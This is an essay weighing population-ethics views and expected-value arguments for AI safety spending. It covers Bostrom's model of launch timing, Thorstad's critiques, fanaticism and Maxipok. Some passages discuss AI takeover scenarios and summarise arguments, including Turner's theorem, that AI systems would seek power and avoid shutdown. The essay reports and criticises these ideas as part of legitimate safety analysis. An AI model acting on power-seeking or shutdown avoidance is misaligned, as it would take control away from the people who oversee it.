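Greaves and MacAskill accept that the value of preventing extinction depends on controversial views in population ethics. They argue that AI risk is different, because a system that took control might settle other star systems in pursuit of its goals and create a vast workforce, probably of other AIs. A large population would then exist whether humans or AI were in control, and our choices would affect how well its members live. Even someone who expects the future to contain more bad than good, and so doesn't want to prevent extinction, has reason to make such a civilization less bad.

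The scope of this argument depends on what the takeover would leave behind. The table compares three outcomes with a future of excellent lives, setting aside the people alive today. The last two columns assume the same population size as in that future.

| View | No sentient beings | Mildly good lives | Miserable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse |
| Average | Worse if future lives would beat the past average | Worse | Worse |
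| Wide person-affecting | No worse | Worse | Worse |
| Narrow, symmetric | No worse | No worse | No worse |
| Narrow, asymmetric | No worse, perhaps better | No worse | Worse |

A system that killed everyone and filled the galaxy with unfeeling machines would count as extinction for these purposes. Person-affecting views therefore support Greaves and MacAskill's claim only in proportion to the chance that a takeover would leave a large sentient population. On a wide view, that chance need not be high. If only 1% of AI catastrophes leave a population whose lives are each worse by the value of a whole good life, $100 of safety spending still does as much good as saving one life, using Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives. That is 40 times as much good as spending $100 on bednets. Bednets would do more good only if the share of such catastrophes were below 0.025%.

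The case is harder to make on narrow views, because the two futures would contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill call such views implausible for this reason. This is the non-identity problem on a cosmic scale, and a philosopher who accepts the result in Clare's case may accept it here too. But few want to say that creating trillions of miserable beings is no worse than creating trillions of happy ones. A narrow view that includes the asymmetry supports preventing takeovers that would cause misery on a large scale, but not those that would only replace excellent lives with drab ones.

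### Speed and safety for people alive now

Even if future people don't count, an AI catastrophe matters because it could kill everyone alive. In 2003 Bostrom supposed that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He placed this loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not the overriding priority it is on the total view.

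But he noted that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, perhaps for billions of subjective years, and he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. If extra years and mental powers don't lose their value sharply as they accumulate, the expected benefit to existing people is enormous. They would need to survive until the technology arrives, though, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe.

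Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this trade-off out in numbers. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's annual death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

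(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

The 97% therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. If life expectancy rises only to 60 and quality stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

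The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Suppose that an immediate launch carries risk p₀ and that safety work removes a constant fraction g of the remaining risk each year. Let r = −ln(1 − g), and let ρ be the rate at which people discount their own future years. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

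| Risk removed per year | Best delay, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best delay, 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |

About 2.5% of existing people die during each year of delay. If progress cuts the risk by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, so waiting isn't worth it. If progress cuts the risk by 50% a year, the risk falls so fast that a long wait is unnecessary. Discounting future years lengthens the optimal delay because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, while the years people might lose soon keep nearly their full value. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better than life now, since impatient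 people then want the improvement sooner.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then, in many scenarios, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret or military projects, and says his models alone do not support any particular policy.

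The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. It leaves out future generations and measures people's interests mainly by the length and quality of their lives, though many also care about what comes after them. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the model in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks that restricting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom disown recommendations that the paper in effect makes.

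In online discussions, some readers also objected that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome, although a badly aligned or tyrannically controlled AI could cause something worse. Others thought it gave too little attention to the chance of extending life without superintelligence. One reader noted that the basic model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, and the first may be even worse because it would probably leave no survivors.

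Bostrom replied that the 97% marks where life expectancy stops rising and is not a level of risk he considers acceptable. He added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view and so is worth working out separately. That is a reasonable defence, but the results change quickly once the other components get any weight. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% progress a year, waiting 22 years instead of 9 lowers existing people's life expectancy by about a tenth, from 774 years to just under 700, and halves the risk of extinction from 32% to 16%. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations should accept the longer wait.

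### Paying for safety out of self-interest

Delay is only one way to buy safety, and spending money may cost existing people much less. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit tests that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a decade-long package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and calculate its value to Americans as follows:

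1. The package costs less than $400 billion and reduces the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
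4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes their share $517 billion.

The benefit to living Americans alone therefore exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think that a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and with less conservative assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The weak point is their judgment that the package would reduce the risk of a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

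Most of the money would go to biological defences, and AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion. On the same valuation, the benefits to living Americans would cover the cost of that part if it reduced the decade's risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. Bostrom's model also supports this kind of spending. If the starting risk is 50%, doubling the rate of safety progress from 5% to 10% a year raises existing people's life expectancy from 774 years to about 910.

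Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on these tests would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on strong longtermism, and that voters would be far more likely to accept it. The total view would still justify much larger sacrifices for much smaller reductions in risk. It would also justify projects that do little for anyone alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such projects only to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them.

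### Uncertainty between axiologies

Someone unsure which axiology is correct still has to decide how much to spend on reducing AI risk. In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord consider extending expected value to this uncertainty by multiplying the value each theory assigns to an option by one's credence in that theory, then adding the results. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the options that are better according to the total view and critical-level views, even for someone with little credence in either.

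Suppose someone has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in a view on which only the 8 billion people alive today matter. If survival would bring 10¹⁴ future lives, the total view contributes 10¹² lives to the value of preventing extinction, and the other view contributes fewer than 10¹⁰. The total view outweighs the other because the value it places on survival grows with the number of future lives. The same is true of critical-level views if those lives are excellent.

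The method needs a common unit of value, and the example assumes that a life counts equally on both theories. It is even less clear how many lives are worth a one-point rise in the average. One could instead scale the theories so that each assigns the same range of value to the available options. A theory with 1% credence would then have roughly 1% of the influence, however many people the future might hold. Under the original scaling, a large enough population determines the choice at any credence above zero. This resembles the problem of fanaticism, where tiny probabilities of enormous value determine every choice.

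Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, concludes more modestly that if we become more confident in the total view, we should put more effort into humanity's long-term survival. That seems right on either scaling, but how much more depends on which we use.

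## Objections to the expected-value calculation

Someone who accepts the total view can still reject the calculations for AI safety spending, because these also assume that the future could hold astronomically many good lives, that we can change the chance of getting that future, and that we should rank options by expected value. David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) grants the total view but argues that such calculations give results that are too high by many orders of magnitude. In his view, they ignore that risk recurs in every century, leave out the dangers that would remain after any one project succeeds, and assume that people will fill whatever space they have.

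### Risk in every century

Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate values a 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk at 10⁸ lives, because 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years. Thorstad points out that this is a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in those billion years. If the risk is r in each century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years is ten million centuries, so even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long requires

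(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸, or r ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The working paper gives the figure as 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, but the formula yields 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Either way, existential risk has to be about two in a million per century, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts this century's risk at one in six. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction is enormous, and that most of it would have to happen in centuries we don't control.

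This shows that a long future requires very low risk, but not that today's donors must achieve the whole reduction themselves. Suppose that, if humanity survives this century, there is a one-in-a-million chance that later generations will reduce risk to almost zero. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point then raises the chance of a billion-year future by 10⁻⁸, which is enough for Bostrom's argument. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely risk is to fall that far.

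Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works out what follows if risk never falls. In the simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century of survival has the same value v and every century carries the same risk r. Suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks as they are:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, a gain of fr.
2. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is 1/r centuries long, counting this one. Surviving is therefore worth v/r.
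3. The action is worth fr × v/r = fv.

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is therefore worth f centuries of welfare, whatever r is. A higher risk makes the reduction larger but shortens the expected future it protects by the same factor. At 10 billion lives a century, removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 100 million lives, and removing all of it is worth only 10 billion.

A project that instead lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points does less good when the background risk is higher. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers risk by 10⁻⁵. If the total risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives, so $1 billion saves 500,000 lives and $100 saves 0.05, only twice as many as $100 of bednets would save. If the total risk is 0.1% per century, $100 saves ten lives. But pessimism about AI in particular raises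 the estimate. If AI accounts for half of the 20% risk and $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, $100 saves five lives.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a published estimate for biosecurity, in which $250 billion of spending reduces the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favourable case, the original estimate was a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Adding a constant total risk of 20% per century raises this to $50, and assuming that the spending reduces risk only in this century raises it to $250. He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved.

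The value of a century might grow as humanity expands. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth under several growth assumptions, in multiples of the present century's value. Cubic growth roughly matches a civilization that settles space at a steady speed in all directions.

| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
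| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

If the value of each century grows quickly, reducing risk can be worth a great deal, but mostly when risk is low. Reducing risk in every future century at once doesn't add much value. Without growth, permanently cutting the risk per century from 20% to 18% is worth five-ninths of the value of one century.

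### How many people will there be?

Estimates of future lives usually start from how many people a planet or galaxy could support. Thorstad objects that resources no longer set the size of the human population. For most of history, people had more children whenever they could feed them. Norms, women's opportunities and family preferences have mattered more since industrialization, and fertility has fallen as countries have grown richer. The world average fell from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 in 2022. In most developed countries, fertility has for decades been too low to maintain the population.

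Thorstad reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 25 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁴, Greaves and MacAskill's calculation gives an expected 0.025 lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending, the same as for bednets.

High-fertility groups might reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the highest-fertility groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' family norms, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will rise to capacity soon, but they are weaker evidence about the next million years. Even a 1% chance of reaching 10¹⁴ lives would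 add 10¹² lives to the expected total. Thorstad also accepts that digital minds designed to expand may be much more likely than humans to approach capacity, so this objection is weakest for the scenarios with the largest populations.

Even a population that keeps expanding may do so slowly. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity begins settling the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Under these assumptions, spending on survival has a higher expected value than spending on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on to the next star, about five light-years away. This lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

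### The time of perils

The calculation again gives large values if risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea that civilizations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this stage may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose this century's risk is 20% and then falls to one in a million per century. Removing 1% of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. Surviving this century would then lead to about a million more centuries, or 10¹⁶ lives at 10 billion per century. This reduction is therefore worth 0.002 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹³ lives, 200,000 times the 100 million it was worth under constant risk.

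More generally, let the danger last N centuries at risk r and then fall to s. The formula in *High risk, low reward* gives the value of the cut as

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is never more than fv, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. That term shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity has to survive the remaining dangerous centuries too. For a 1% cut in a 20% risk, the formula gives these numbers of lives:

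| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 billion | 355 million | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 20 billion | 2.8 billion | 100 million |
| One in a million | 20 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 460 million |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this far this soon. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce risk by a factor of many thousands. Better international cooperation would help because each country currently considers only part of the harm a catastrophe would do. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have less than seven times as much at stake as either country does.

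Economic growth might also make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner models a society that grows richer, gets less from each extra unit of consumption, and therefore shifts more of its workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that consumption drives risk in the model, whereas most of the feared dangers come from technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that society allocates resources optimally, which is doubtful when every country would prefer others to pay for safety.

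Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes this century at only one in ten thousand. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

### Could AI make humanity safe?

Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage every other risk. Forethought, a research organisation, describes how such control could last. An AI system that enforces a constitution could store backups of itself in many places and reload earlier versions to check that its goals hadn't changed. Human institutions can't do either, so past governments are a poor guide to how long such a system could last.

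Alignment alone would not secure lasting safety, because rival states whose AI systems faithfully followed instructions could still go to war or build new weapons. Lasting safety seems to require either a dominant power or a very durable agreement, and it would have to hold against technologies not yet invented. Keeping risk down to one in a million per century would be hard under any arrangement, and the argument that it can be done is still mostly a description of how it might work. But if AI is the most likely way out of the time of perils, preventing an AI catastrophe would preserve that way out as well as remove one danger.

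An online reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that a small chance of lasting safety is enough to keep the value of reducing risk very large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that, if we avert one catastrophe, nothing else destroys humanity before then. Together these divide the 20 trillion lives in the example above by 100, leaving 200 billion, still 2,000 times the constant-risk figure. The contribution of lasting safety would fall below 100 million lives only if the combined probability were under one in 200,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a full billion years.

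I think this reply succeeds against anyone who treats constant risk as certain, and Thorstad hasn't given grounds for a credence as low as one in 200,000. But as one reader of the post observed, the reply changes the argument. Supporters now have to claim that a dangerous technology, if handled well, could remove nearly all other risks, and people who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to accept this.

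Thorstad has also questioned whether AI poses much of a risk. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) examines the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power because power helps achieve it. He replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity.

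A well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues seems to support the prediction. Roughly, if an agent's rewards for different states are swapped in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Shutdown closes off nearly all options, so most of these goals favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that counting goals is little help in predicting which ones training will produce. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would be monstrous, but it doesn't follow that the person nearly became a monster. He also notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing control of the world.

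These criticisms of the theorem are fair, but Thorstad's evidence about actual systems is much weaker. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A chatbot's answer about an obvious atrocity is little evidence of how newer systems behave when they carry out long tasks on their own. Thorstad also shows only that some leading arguments fail to establish that the risk is high, not that it is low. If his criticisms led someone to lower their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.001%, safety spending would still do more good than spending on bednets, even on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives.

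### Bad futures and unknown effects

On the total view, a large future is worth protecting only if its total welfare is positive. Suppose the future will contain either a vast number of good lives or equally many miserable ones. If the misery would be as intense as the happiness, survival has positive expected value when the chance of the good future is above 50%. If the misery would be ten times as intense, the chance has to be above about 91%. In either case, a larger population makes a wrong guess worse.

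Forethought gives some reasons for optimism. Some future people will probably try to do as much good as they can, and far fewer will try to do as much harm as they can. Humans can feel terrible pain more easily than great joy, but this may be a product of evolution. An injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, and no benefit can improve them as quickly. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joys as intense as our worst pains. But this is speculation about beings that don't exist yet, and a capacity for joy would do little to protect any that others create to suffer or to work without regard for their welfare.

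Even someone confident that the future will be good may not know which actions make a good outcome more likely, a problem known as cluelessness. In Thorstad's example, driving down the street might kill the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent, and the government might have been a bad one. If we have no more reason to expect one result than the other, the two cancel out in an expected-value calculation. Cases are harder when there are real arguments on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

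Longtermists have hoped that existential risk avoids this problem, because we can identify some threats now and act against them directly. Thorstad replies that if earlier calculations missed three important factors, they have probably missed others. In AI safety, one such factor could be that research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them more profitable and brings dangerous ones sooner. If $1 billion of such research prevented 10⁻⁵ of risk but added 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ by speeding up development, then on the restricted estimate it would lose 100 million lives in expectation instead of saving a billion. A huge future can't make up for uncertainty about whether a project helps, because it multiplies the harm from mistakes as much as the benefit from successes. Cluelessness doesn't, however, show that safety work does harm.

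### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

The reply that a small credence is enough also has much more extreme implications. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* assigns a 0.01% chance to a future of 10⁵² happy people, which gives an expected 10⁴⁸ people. Reducing extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives. On this reasoning, we should let everyone now alive die if that were necessary to achieve such a reduction. Philosophers call the willingness to accept trades like this fanaticism.

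In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the player receives 2ⁿ units of value if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A person who maximizes expected value would therefore give up any finite amount to play. According to one post, the future also has infinite expected value if there is any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. One reader objected that every available action leaves some chance of that result, so every action has infinite expected value and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

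The case for AI safety need not rely on such tiny probabilities. A $100 donation that lowers risk by 10⁻¹² is a small part of a larger effort whose chance of success may be substantial. The more serious worry is how much probability to give an enormous future. If risk stayed at 20% per century, the chance of surviving the million years in the restricted estimate would be about 10⁻⁹⁶⁹, so nearly all of the expected value comes from the possibility that risk falls. The argument relies on a tiny probability if someone gives that possibility a one-in-a-billion chance, but not if they give it 10%.

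One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. Let S be the sum of welfare and let the value of an outcome be f(S), where f always rises with S but never passes some maximum. When there is no uncertainty, this ranks outcomes exactly as the total view does. But it drops the premise that value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, so beyond some point a better outcome no longer makes up for a smaller chance of reaching it. Forethought illustrates the appeal of a limit with a future that has 100 billion free and wonderfully happy people at any time, no war and very little suffering. Hardly anyone would swap a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

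Bounding value has serious costs, however:

- The value of an action now depends on how much welfare exists elsewhere. The happiness of ancient societies or distant aliens could affect whether we should reduce AI risk, though it seems irrelevant.
- If that background welfare is very large, the limit may make little practical difference. Our choices then change the total only slightly, and over a small enough range any smooth curve is close to a straight line.
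- A matching limit on badness is hard to accept. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, however large it already was. But if only goodness has a limit, and a happy solar system already comes close to it, a universe of suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, because about that many star systems are within reach. Any chance of it above one in 10²² would then make human survival bad in expectation.

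One could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold. But whether a choice is worth making would then depend on whether it is assessed alone or together with others. A threshold of one in a billion, for example, would rule out a single $100 donation to AI safety but not the $1 billion programme it helps fund. These problems don't show that fanaticism is right, but they explain why some philosophers accept it.

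### Survival and quality

*Beyond Existential Risk* (William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, Forethought, January 2026) argues that even if a long future is possible and we should maximize expected value, reducing existential risk may not be the best way to improve that future. The paper argues against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

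Let P be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. Measuring value from the level a catastrophe would leave, and writing b for doing nothing and x for some action, the gain from acting is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. The maxipok rule covers only the first term.

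In the main example, advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If K_b is 100, the first term, from removing the risk, is +1, and the second, from the less valuable future, is −5. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

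That result depends on the danger passing by itself. If the 1% risk returned every century, humanity could expect about 99 more centuries without the government. With a government that permanently cut the risk to one in a million, it could expect a million more centuries, worth 950,000 after the 5% loss. Giving up some quality for safety could therefore be well worth it if nothing else would end the time of perils, but not if that time is about to end anyway.

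Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, since improving the futures in which humanity survives would then gain little. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilizations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments that could change their mind. Growing wealth may lead people to spend more on their ideals, but those ideals could be mistaken. People might, for example, build endless temples to a favoured god.

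Another argument for a two-outcome future is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary good uses, so any society that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they argue that even if it is true, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some of them may use their share in the best way. The future could then have anything from almost none to all of its possible value, and giving slightly more space to the groups that use it best would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. With very many groups, the total value might become predictable and hard to change, so their argument is strongest if only a few groups divide up space.

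A defender of Maxipok could say instead that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. This could happen because AI systems enforce them, or because whoever first settles a star system can defend it indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that if only extinction had lasting effects, the goal would be to ensure that some civilization descended from ours survives, even one run by AI systems that had replaced us, so aligning AI would no longer be a priority.

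Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Some critics would instead have longtermists work on anything that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including the rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing up space. But Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful despite some counterexamples. Rival governments can also agree more easily to avoid extinction than on what a good future would be.
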